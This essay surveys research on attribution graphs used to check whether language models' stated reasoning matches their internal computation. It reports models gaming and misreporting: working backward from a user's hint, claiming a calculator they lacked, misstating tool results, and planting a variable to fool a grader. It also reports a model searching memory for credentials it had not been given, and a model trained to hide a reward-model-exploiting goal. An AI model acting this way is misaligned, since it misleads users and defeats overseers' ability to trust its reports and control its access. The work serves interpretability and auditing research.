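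In the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning leads to the user's answer every time. When the user suggests 3, which is correct, Haiku confirms it using a clearly wrong cosine. In the square root problem, Haiku calculates 0.8 every time and answers 4 even when the user disagrees.

The square root chains are not entirely accurate about the model's own work, however. When the user claimed 2 or 3, Haiku got 4, noted the disagreement, repeated the calculation, got 4 again, and only then wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect. Lindsey and colleagues call this bizarre. The original calculation was correct, so that statement is false, even though the model seems to have actually done the arithmetic before it. A graph for one digit can support a judgment about the step that produced the digit, but judging the rest of the chain requires separate evidence.

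### Would varying the hint have been enough?

The table is good evidence that the graph wasn't needed. The cosine of 23423 can't depend on what the user believes, so the changing values already prove that the model used the hint. They also suggest that it worked backward from the user's answer. If that answer is 3, any cosine from 0.6 up to 0.8 would fit, because the floor removes the remainder. Haiku wrote exactly 0.6, the solution to $5x = 3$, and in the other three cases it also wrote exactly one fifth of the user's number. Actually calculating the cosine would hardly ever give such a value.

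The table is also evidence against two other explanations. If the model had ignored its own arithmetic and copied the hint at the end, the cosine would have stayed the same when the hint changed. If it had roughly estimated the cosine and used the hint only when it was unsure, it would probably have rejected some of the hints, since 0.2 and 0.8 are far apart. Four short prompts therefore provide most of the evidence for backward reasoning, and they don't require a dictionary of 30 million features.

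The graph does add some detail. It shows that the model took the 5 partly from its own earlier line, which varying the hint doesn't reveal. One could test this without a graph by changing that line to "Multiplying this by 10" and checking whether the cosine becomes 0.4, but the idea for the test comes from the graph. The graph also explains the particular answer the user received. The table combines four answers, and a model might not use the same method in all of them.

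The graph adds more in the square root problem. If the answer stays the same when the hint changes, we know that the model didn't need the hint, but not what it used instead. The graph shows where the 8 came from.

The biggest potential advantage of a graph is that it can reveal an influence nobody thought to vary. This could be valuable for a long prompt, where one would otherwise have to vary dozens of possible influences one by one. But the cosine example doesn't demonstrate this, because the researchers planted the hint themselves. Lindsey and colleagues say they began with a clear guess about the result, that the example is somewhat artificial, and that it doesn't simulate an audit in which the investigator has no strong expectations. They suggest applying the method to unfaithful reasoning that occurs without a planted hint. The ambiguous pairs of questions Arcuschin and colleagues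 collected would be a natural place to start.

Expecting a particular result also makes it easier to read too much into a graph. Someone who already suspects that the model divided 4 by 5 will be quick to label a feature "4/5 → 0.8". The researchers reduced this risk by fixing their labels before the interventions, and the exact fifths in the table independently support the label. If the prompt couldn't be varied so neatly, a reader would have to rely much more on the labels.

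### Explanations after the answer

Haiku's account of how it adds two numbers is wrong in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for 36+59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3+5+1=9).

The graph for the answer 95 has separate paths for the approximate size and the last digit. One path adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other looks up the last digit, 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same groups of features in this conversation as in a prompt containing only the sum, so the wording of the question doesn't seem to have changed the method.

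Haiku's explanation is partly right, since "6+9=15" is close to what happens on the path for the last digit. But the graph contains nothing like carrying a 1 or adding the tens separately. The rival account of addition, in which models rotate numbers around circles, doesn't include carrying either, so the conclusion holds under either account.

This case also differs because the model wrote its explanation after giving its answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the 95, whereas the written cosine did influence the final answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which people wrote about their own methods. It learns to add through a separate process that gradually adjusts its parameters, and that process doesn't require the model's method to match its explanation.

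A model's later explanations can still be related to its earlier steps. In an example from the same paper, Haiku read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and slightly abnormal liver tests. It had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. It then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication of which visual disturbances are a warning sign.

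Here the graph supports the explanation. The word "preeclampsia" doesn't appear in the prompt, but features for the condition were active before Haiku answered. Their strongest inputs came from features for pregnancy, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, another sign of the condition. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, both Haiku's question and its explanation changed. It asked about decreased appetite and said it suspected a gallbladder problem.

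It may be easier for a model to report how it reaches a diagnosis than how it adds numbers, because the intermediate step in diagnosis is a named concept and the medical texts in the training data give the same kind of reasons. This is only a guess based on two examples, but it suggests that whether a model can explain its reasoning depends on the problem, and may depend on whether people solve that problem using the same steps as the model.

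In another medical example, the graph didn't settle whether Haiku's stated reason, though a good one, was its actual reason. A man had become tired and short of breath over a month, and his ankles were swelling. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain and explained that this was partly because it could point to a more acute and life-threatening heart condition. The graph contained features for heart failure, with input from the swollen ankles and shortness of breath, and features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But the coronary features received only weak input from the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger had influenced its choice.

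### Not knowing, inventing and working backward

All three mismatches count as unfaithful, but they have different consequences for someone who relies on the model. Comparing each explanation with what an accurate one would have been can show the difference.

An accurate explanation of how the model adds 36+59 would describe an estimate combined with a memorized last digit. The model's method works, so the user can trust the answer but not the model's explanation. The explanation is wrong because the model lacks self-knowledge, and there is no sign that it had access to the real method and hid it.

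When the model was asked for the cosine without a hint, an accurate explanation would have been that it guessed. As far as anyone can tell, it did no real calculation, and its false mention of a calculator makes the guess look reliable. In this case the user should distrust both the answer and the explanation.

For the cosine problem with a hint, an accurate explanation from Haiku would have included that it divided the user's answer by 5. The explanation it gave is probably the most misleading of the three, because the user had asked it to check the answer. Haiku would apparently have confirmed 1, 2 or 3 just as readily, so its confirmation gave the user no reason to be more confident.

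Lindsey and colleagues call this last case motivated reasoning. The term fits the direction of the calculation, from conclusion to premises, but the graph doesn't show a motive. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to the user's answer. The researchers suggest that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or to the use of hints may be involved, but they did not find them in the graph.

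A more charitable interpretation is that Haiku relied on the user's work because it can't calculate the cosine of 23423 directly. The user says they have done so by hand, and if they are right, the cosine must be at least 0.8 and less than 1. A sensible person might also rely on the user's work, but would then say so. On this interpretation, using the hint is reasonable, and the fault is presenting the result as an independent confirmation. The graph and the interventions fit either interpretation, because they show that the model worked backward but not whether it did so to please the user.

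Working backward isn't suspicious in itself, since Haiku also does it when writing poetry. In the couplet that ends with "rabbit", the researchers also computed a graph for the earlier word "like", in "like a starving rabbit". The features for the planned word were active there and promoted a comparison that would lead up to it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. They also injected a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. The same ability to write towards a target might produce both the rhyme and the false cosine. A tool that flagged every backward step would flag a lot of ordinary writing, and a reader would still need to compare each step with the model's stated reasoning.

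### Later work on agreement and rationalization

Most later studies of sycophancy and rationalized answers have used other methods, and some address what the cosine graph leaves out. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, for example, examines attention heads, the parts of the model that would have carried the user's 4 to the place where Haiku used it.

In one experiment, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) switched off all of a model's attention heads, then restored the ones that seemed most important for both sycophancy and lying. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, restoring two of the 208 heads brought sycophancy back to its normal rate on the test, 32%. The 27-billion-parameter version needed eight heads to return to its normal rate. In Microsoft's Phi-4, restoring one of 1,600 heads raised the rate from 1% to 41%.

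This is good evidence that a few heads can be enough to produce sycophancy, but weaker evidence about how an intact model works. Phi-4's normal rate was only 1%, so with one head restored it was far more sycophantic than usual. The other heads presumably suppress the behavior, and a model without them differs from the intact one in important ways. In Mistral-7B, the restored heads moved the model towards agreement but never enough to change an answer. The experiment also doesn't show what a model does with the user's claim once a head has passed it on, which the cosine graph does show.

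*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) builds a graph of sycophancy in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its nodes are mostly the whole outputs of attention and MLP layers. Such a graph avoids the errors of a transcoder because every node is a real part of the model, but it can show that a layer contributes to sycophancy without showing that the layer divided 4 by 5. The study also used pairs of opposite instructions, one calling for sycophantic answers and the other for non-sycophantic ones, so its results may not apply to a model that defers to a user without being told to.

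Probes have provided larger-scale evidence that a model's answer is sometimes set before it writes any reasoning. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) concludes that this happens often in instruction-tuned models. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) applied probes to the behavior in the cosine example, where the model writes a chain of thought that supports a hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this behavior about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the whole chain.

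This comparison is impressive, though a larger model might have been a better judge of the text. It also suggests a sensible way to combine probes with attribution graphs. A trained probe takes little computation and can scan thousands of answers, but *Catching rationalization in the act* leaves open which features the probes rely on and whether those features cause the behavior. An attribution graph could help resolve both questions for a few of the answers a probe flags. In the cosine example, a probe might have detected that Haiku was about to rationalize, but it wouldn't have found the division by 5.

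Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, includes attribution graphs among the interpretability methods that the company tried as practical tools for investigating the model's behavior. One behavior it investigated was misrepresenting tool results, which closely resembles Haiku's imaginary calculator but is potentially more serious because Opus 4.6 has real tools.

A graph has also cast doubt on whether reasoning models write "Wait" because they have noticed a mistake. These models often propose an answer, write "Wait", and go over the problem again. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced one such "Wait", which followed a proposed answer of 70. The graph uses features trained to capture the difference between a base model and the reasoning model it became. The largest contributions to the "Wait" came from features that promote words associated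 with backtracking, and the 70 itself did not contribute meaningfully.

If the graph is right, the "Wait" didn't come from examining the 70 and finding it doubtful. The model may simply have learned that this is a good place to reconsider, as a student might check every answer. The habit could still be useful, because the second attempt may catch a real mistake, but a reader would be wrong to take the "Wait" as a sign of doubt about that particular answer. This is one case study, and the graph doesn't break down the computation that the reasoning model inherited from the base model. The analysis would be worth repeating on the square root problem, where Haiku wrote "Wait" after appearing to notice that its answer differed from the user's. Varying the user's answer there shows that the disagreement prompts the remark, so a graph of that "Wait" should lead back to both answers.

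## Finding a motive the model was trained to hide

In the cosine problem, the number that swayed Haiku was in the prompt. A model can also learn a goal in training that no prompt mentions, and it can be trained not to talk about that goal. Its written reasoning is then unlikely to reveal the goal, and the prompt contains no hint that researchers could vary to test for it. Lindsey and colleagues tried attribution graphs on such a model, which Marks and colleagues had built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025).

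### A model that tries to please its graders

The model's hidden goal concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Reward models have biases, so they sometimes give high scores to answers that people wouldn't prefer. The training data for Marks and colleagues' model included fictional text about an Oxford study of these biases. For example, according to this text, reward models favor chocolate in recipes and encouragement to vote in political discussions.

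Marks and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to act on some of the biases and held out others for testing. They also penalized it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

As fine-tuning went on, the model increasingly acted on the held-back biases, and even on new ones described in a prompt. For example, it more often followed a poem with an extra verse about the poem, though it had no direct training to do so. This is good evidence that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits. But behavior alone doesn't show whether the model used that strategy in any particular answer.

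### A feature active in every conversation

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from before fine-tuning. That data included the fictional text about the biases but no conversations between a user and an assistant. In pretraining text, one of the transcoder's features was active almost exclusively on passages about the Oxford study or its biases.

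The researchers then took 100 short questions and statements and formatted each as the start of a conversation, with the assistant about to reply. The feature was active in all 100. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", which relates to one of the biases. Five other features seemed connected to the biases, though the text that activated them was harder to interpret. They were active in 19% to 100% of the conversations and in at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

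Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model represents the biases whenever it plays the assistant, whatever the topic. They think fine-tuning most likely created this link, because tying the biases to the assistant character was the simplest way to learn the goal.

The transcoder wasn't trained on conversations, so its features could be misfiring on an unfamiliar format, and the count of 100 out of 100 can't rule this out. The interventions are better evidence, because suppressing a feature that merely misfires shouldn't remove the particular behaviors that the biases predict.

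### Three biased answers

In the first example, a user asked for a one-line poem. The model wrote one, then added a verse beginning "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". The researchers computed a graph for the word "And". The bias features were active and got most of their input from features for the conversation format and for AI. The bias features and features for poetry together activated features for adding something to a text that seems finished, and some of these promoted "And now". When the researchers inhibited the bias features, the probability of a verse about the task fell from about 48% to about 12%.

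In the second, a user asked for some top law schools. The model listed five, added a sentence about their strengths and started a new paragraph. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from that point. In 56% of them, the model encouraged the user to vote, which was one of the trained biases, and in 42% it advised the user to call 911, which was one of the held-back biases.

The graph for the first word of the new paragraph shows how the advice to call 911 and the advice to vote could arise. The bias features combined with features for law to activate features for phrases like "by the way", for reporting emergencies or suspicious activity, and for voting. Originally, 49 of the 50 continuations contained one of the two pieces of advice. Inhibiting the bias features reduced that to three, all of which advised calling 911.

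This also explains how features that are active in every conversation can have different effects in each. The topic determines which bias is relevant, and the bias features have an effect only in combination with features for that topic.

In the third example, a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, and the model answered "Chocolate". The graph shows the bias features promoting this answer only weakly, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features that are active on recipes without chocolate, such as those for herbs, promote "chocolate" more strongly, without any input from the bias features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had also hardwired a tendency to suggest chocolate whenever the topic is food.

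Even so, when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables". The weak path was apparently enough to decide between two close candidates. "Vegetables" is a sensible answer, so the intervention didn't just disrupt the model.

An honest explanation of this answer would have to mention both the habit and the goal. Someone who knew about the hidden goal and saw only the answer would probably have attributed it entirely to the goal. The graph separates the two influences, and the intervention shows that the smaller one still mattered.

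### Why a real audit would be harder

Lindsey and colleagues knew what the model was hiding, so they could choose prompts likely to trigger a bias, compute a graph for the word where the biased part began, and look for features related to reward models. An auditor without this knowledge would have to find the right word among thousands, and might not recognize the relevant features in the graph.

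The training data also described the biases in plain language, so the transcoder could learn a feature for them. The researchers could then label that feature by reading the passages that activated it. A goal that a model learned only from rewards might have no such feature, or might be spread across many features that seem unrelated.

The model's behavior was also easy to notice, because advice to call 911 stands out in a list of law schools. If a model acted on its goal only in rare circumstances, an auditor would have few answers to trace.

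One part of the method might work even if the auditor doesn't know the goal. An auditor could list the features that are active in nearly every conversation but rarely in other text, and check for suspicious ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this as a promising way to find a model's most ingrained characteristics. The list would presumably include many harmless features, such as ones for answering questions, but a feature about exploiting reward models would stand out. The auditor could make this list without an attribution graph, then use a graph to find out what a suspicious feature does.

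### If the auditor finds nothing

Lindsey and colleagues write that their method might "get lucky" and catch a problem, but is very likely to miss an important one. They think that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence against the model being dangerous if a developer used the method in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use.

A simple calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous hidden goal before anyone looks, and $d$ the chance that the search would find such a goal if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is

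$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. If the search would catch a quarter of such goals, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 16%. If it would catch 90%, the probability falls to about 2%. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured $d$ for attribution graphs. It could be much higher or lower than the quarter of prompts that gave the researchers satisfying insight.

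Looking at more prompts would help, but the graphs aren't independent checks. If the transcoder has no feature for the goal, every graph will miss it. To estimate $d$, researchers could train many models with different hidden goals and count how many of those goals auditors find without being told what they are.

A positive finding is easier to use because the auditor can test it. When the researchers inferred from the graph that the bias features led to the advice about voting, they could suppress those features and watch the advice disappear. An auditor can't run a similar test on a feature that the transcoder never learned.

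### Graphs in system cards

AI developers often publish a system card with a new model that describes its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic first included a detailed alignment assessment, a check for harmful goals and behavior, in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, was the first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used attribution graphs to study two puzzling behaviors. The features in those graphs came from a weakly causal crosscoder, a relative of the cross-layer transcoder.

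The first behavior was misreporting tool results. In one test, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a math problem and a tool that returned 492, although the correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. In an initial analysis, the researchers found active features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether the model was deliberately misleading the user.

The graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, a feature for numbers ending in 91, from that earlier calculation, outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, from the tool's output. Anthropic concluded that the model gave the corrected number for this reason, not because it intended to deceive.

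However, features for deception became active after the model wrote "491". The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in words. Applied to the token after "491", the oracle described the assistant as trying to give a subtly wrong answer. When the researchers had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it produced replies like "hmm, are you sure?" Anthropic takes these results as evidence that the model noticed the discrepancy afterward and interpreted its own report as misleading.

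The graph is stronger evidence of where the 491 came from than of intent. A model lying about the tool would probably also take 491 from its own earlier calculation. The timing of the deception features favors the innocent explanation, because they were active after the number. Anthropic's account of the case doesn't include an intervention. One could suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and check whether the model reports 492. A better test of intent would be to suppress any deception features active before the number and see whether the false report remains.

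Later experiments show why it is risky to infer intent from a feature's label. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes an early version of the model searching a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Strengthening this feature made the model search less, because it refused to continue more often. Weakening it also reduced the search, but the model then tried to do the task by ordinary means. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the idea that it is wrong. A deception feature might likewise be active because the model is planning to deceive, or because it recognizes something as deceptive.

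The second graph for Opus 4.6 concerns what Anthropic calls answer thrashing. During training, the model repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote that it kept putting 48 by accident and that a demon had possessed it, and finally gave 48 as its answer. The correct answer was 24, but an error in the training data had led to higher rewards for answering 48.

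Anthropic traced the 48 in the graph back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. When applied to a token in the problem, the activation oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both findings suggest that the model had memorized the wrong answer, and the known error in the rewards explains why. The account of this case doesn't include an intervention either, but the reward error is strong independent evidence.

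The chain of thought in this case contains an unusually open account of the conflict between the two numbers, but not its cause. The written calculation leads to 24, so it can't explain the final answer. A reader could see this without a graph, but couldn't see that the 48 traced back to the problem statement. Anthropic often saw this behavior on problems with incorrect reward labels and did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use.

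The activation oracle's support for both graphs deserves some caution. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic calls the tool an activation verbalizer and warns that it can make up details that don't match the model's internal activity. Anthropic considers the tool's output solid evidence only when it consistently mentions the same concept, especially across several tokens.

That card lists sparse autoencoder features, activation verbalizers and steering as recurring methods, but not attribution graphs. Steering means adding a vector to the model's internal activity to see how its behavior changes. The researchers also sometimes calculated how much individual features affected an output, without tracing a path through other features. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 again reported steering experiments and automated monitoring of internal activity. *Debugging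 misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025), an OpenAI research post rather than a system card, describes a related method for studying misaligned answers.

Like a probe, monitoring can cover a lot of text without showing whether a suspicious feature influenced the output. For example, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps. The model used macros anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. Its written output didn't explain why. The activation verbalizer described the variable as a trick to fool an automated grader, but Anthropic didn't test whether this apparent reasoning affected what the model wrote.

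## Computation the graphs do not show

Attribution graphs often fail to explain an output. Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say the rate is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they found satisfying. The cases they published come from the successful quarter, which they describe as a biased sample. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

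The success rate for written reasoning could well be lower. Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs tend to fail for prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, responses with no single decisive token, long chains of internal steps, obscure names or garbled language, questions about why the model did *not* do something, and outputs that copy an earlier word. A chain of thought is often long and may have no single decisive token, and its final answer often copies a result the model has just written.

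If a step is missing from a graph, the model may not have taken it, or the graph may have failed to capture it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether Haiku planned rhymes in only those poems or whether the transcoder lacked the right features for the rest. An investigator who compares a model's written reasoning with an incomplete graph could therefore conclude that the model invented a step it actually took. They could also miss an influence that the model didn't mention, because it isn't in the graph either.

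### Why the model attended there

The software that builds a graph holds the model's attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose examples where this matters little, but found many others where it makes the graph essentially useless.

One of these is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which show that the model copied the name but not why it copied that word and not another. The likely reason is an induction head, a type of attention head that earlier research found in small models. It attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and copies it. "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time, so the model predicts it again. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be seen as a step backward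 here, because older methods could explain why the model copied "Sally".

In another example, the user asks when World War II ended and offers three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. But they appear to work by attracting attention to the option, and the graph has no edges for that kind of effect.

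Suppose Haiku had said it chose B because the war ended in 1945. An investigator who found nothing about the war on the path to B might wrongly conclude that the model made up this reason afterward.

A graph could also wrongly clear a model of using a hint, and the standard hint tests seem particularly prone to this error because they use multiple-choice questions. A remark that a professor favors option A could activate the "correct answer" features on that option, which would then draw the model's attention to it. The graph would trace the answer to the letter A in the list and might contain no path from the remark. This mechanism is speculative, but the graph couldn't rule it out. The hint in the cosine problem was easier to trace because the model used the user's 4 in a calculation, so the number itself passed along the edges.

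A graph with fixed attention can still show which copy of a word or number the model used. If a user suggests 4 and the model's own arithmetic also gives 4, the source of the edges would suggest whether the model copied the user's 4 or used its own result. This is useful for checking a chain of thought, even if the graph can't show why the model attended to one copy over the other.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

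Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap four months later. For any two positions in the text, an attention head computes a score, and it then turns its scores into weights that add up to 1. Write $x_q$ for the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query side) and $x_k$ for the residual stream at the position the information may come from (the key side). Leaving out some details that vary between models, the score is

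$$s = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to write each residual stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. The score then splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j \;+\; \text{terms involving the constants and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activity and vector of a feature on the query side, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature on the key side. A large positive term means that the pair raised the score. If a hundred features are active at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort the terms by size and examine the largest.

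They also need to know which heads are responsible for an edge in the graph. This is hard to calculate with transcoders, because information can pass through several heads on its way from one feature to another. In a model with 12 heads per layer, it can go through any of the 12 or bypass them all, which gives 13⁵ or about 370,000 routes across five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore built their graphs from autoencoder features at every layer, with edges only between neighboring layers. Information then passes through at most one head per edge, and the contribution of head $h$ to the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

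$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right)\alpha^{h}_{s \to t}$$

The term in parentheses measures how well the information the head carries from the source aligns with the target, and $\alpha$ is the attention weight between their positions.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, this revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the title before a first name, which marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of these heads' scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

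They had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to the name.

For the World War II question, the relevant heads attend to whichever option has active "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing these features on option B and activating them on A or C changed the model's answer. The method only partly explains how the model identified 1945 as correct. The graph suggests that features for 1945 and for the end of the war combine, but error nodes hide the details.

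The result most relevant to written reasoning is about how models check a statement. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism one would expect, in which the model recalls the color of bananas and compares it with the color in the question.

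The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. Again, the researchers saw no clear evidence that the model worked out the sum first. They found that features for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with a feature for the 5 in the question. So if a model writes that it calculated 18 + 5 and got 23, it may only have recognized that the numbers fit, which may be a reliable check but isn't the calculation it described. The features alone would be a poor guide to this difference, because in the banana example fairly similar features on the word "banana" led to both verdicts, and the two cases differed mainly in which heads carried the information.

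The main drawback of this method is that it loses the linear edges that transcoders provide. The graphs go through the original MLP layers again, so an edge may be hard to interpret or may hold only for that prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this because the two alternatives they tried accumulated more error across layers, until error nodes dominated the graphs. Finding out why a head did not attend to another position also requires manual inspection, which matters because positions compete for attention.

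The cosine problem would be a good test of the method, because the pairs of features that led Haiku to attend to the user's 4 might show whether that attention had anything to do with agreeing with the user.

### Replacing the attention layers

Another approach is to train a sparse replacement for attention, much as a transcoder replaces an MLP layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call their version Lorsa. They argue that attention heads, like neurons, often do several jobs each, and that one job is often spread over several heads. They found that about 25% of the units Lorsa learned were spread over more than one of the original heads. Attributing scores to the original heads, as Kamath and colleagues do, may therefore mix unrelated jobs.

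Lorsa gives each layer thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at each token. Each head adds a multiple of a single vector to the residual stream, and the multiple at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is what the head reads at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ is its attention from $i$ to $j$. A researcher can therefore see how much each earlier token contributed. In Llama-3.1-8B, for the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three.

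He et al. also recovered known types of attention head, including induction heads. In automated tests on a small model, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 attention heads in each layer with about 32,000, which increases the attention parameters per layer from 64 million to 512 million. Across all 32 layers, that is about 16 billion parameters, twice the size of the whole model. Most of the new heads are never active, which wastes much of this capacity. Lorsa also introduces its own errors. The most important limitation here is that groups of 128 heads share the weights that determine where they attend, which makes it less clear that one can understand each head's attention separately.

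Researchers have since combined the two kinds of replacement. The 2026 version of the paper, by He and colleagues, reports an early attempt to make an entire toy model sparse, which revealed clean circuits. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that builds graphs with both transcoder features and Lorsa heads for Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the pairs of features that made the head attend where it did. Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, and we don't yet know how well the approach works on models the size of Haiku.

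### Steps hidden in error nodes

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path that reaches one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes block the trace completely. A user asked Haiku for harmful software in a message with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active when it began its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find out what had activated these features.

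If Haiku had explained that it refused because it recognized the software's purpose, the graph couldn't have confirmed or contradicted that explanation. The model might have deciphered the request, or it might have treated scrambled text as suspicious in itself.

This failure is unsurprising because a transcoder learns from ordinary text and is likely to do badly on text very different from that. A chain of thought in unusual shorthand would probably cause the same problem, as would one about an obscure subject for which the transcoder has no features.

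Errors also accumulate over long chains of internal steps, so graphs are least complete when a model does a lot of reasoning in its layers. This is also when its written reasoning is most likely to leave something out.

Better transcoders have helped only a little so far. Zhuo and colleagues compared four types of transcoder on the same 100 prompts. Letting the number of active features vary across layers raised the replacement score (the share of influence that can be traced to the prompt) by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over the comparable per-layer transcoder.

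Using the model's own neurons as nodes avoids the problem, because neurons reproduce an MLP layer exactly. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph with every neuron has a replacement score of 1. But such a graph is enormous, and with only 10 to 100 active units, some public transcoders score higher than neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), however, finds that circuits built from neuron activity perform about as well as circuits built from autoencoder features. Even so, a perfect replacement score means only that every path leads back to the prompt. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a person may still be unable to tell what the model computed along those paths.

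### Features that stayed inactive

A graph contains only the features that were active on the prompt, so it can't show what the model would have done if something hadn't suppressed it. Lindsey and colleagues found an important case of this while studying how Haiku avoids making things up. They asked which sport Michael Batkin (an invented name) plays, and Haiku apologized and said it couldn't find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

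Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default whenever Haiku replies to a user, so it doesn't need to detect that a name is unknown in order to decline. When it recognizes a name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress these default features, and the model answers. Because the "can't answer" features are then mostly inactive, an ordinary graph of the answer "Basketball" would leave out most of this mechanism.

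The researchers found it by looking for features that were active on at least one of the two prompts and tracing what suppressed them on the other. To test the result, they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt. Haiku had been almost certain to begin with an apology, but with this change it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. However, activating features for unknown names on the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku decline, so this account of the mechanism is incomplete.

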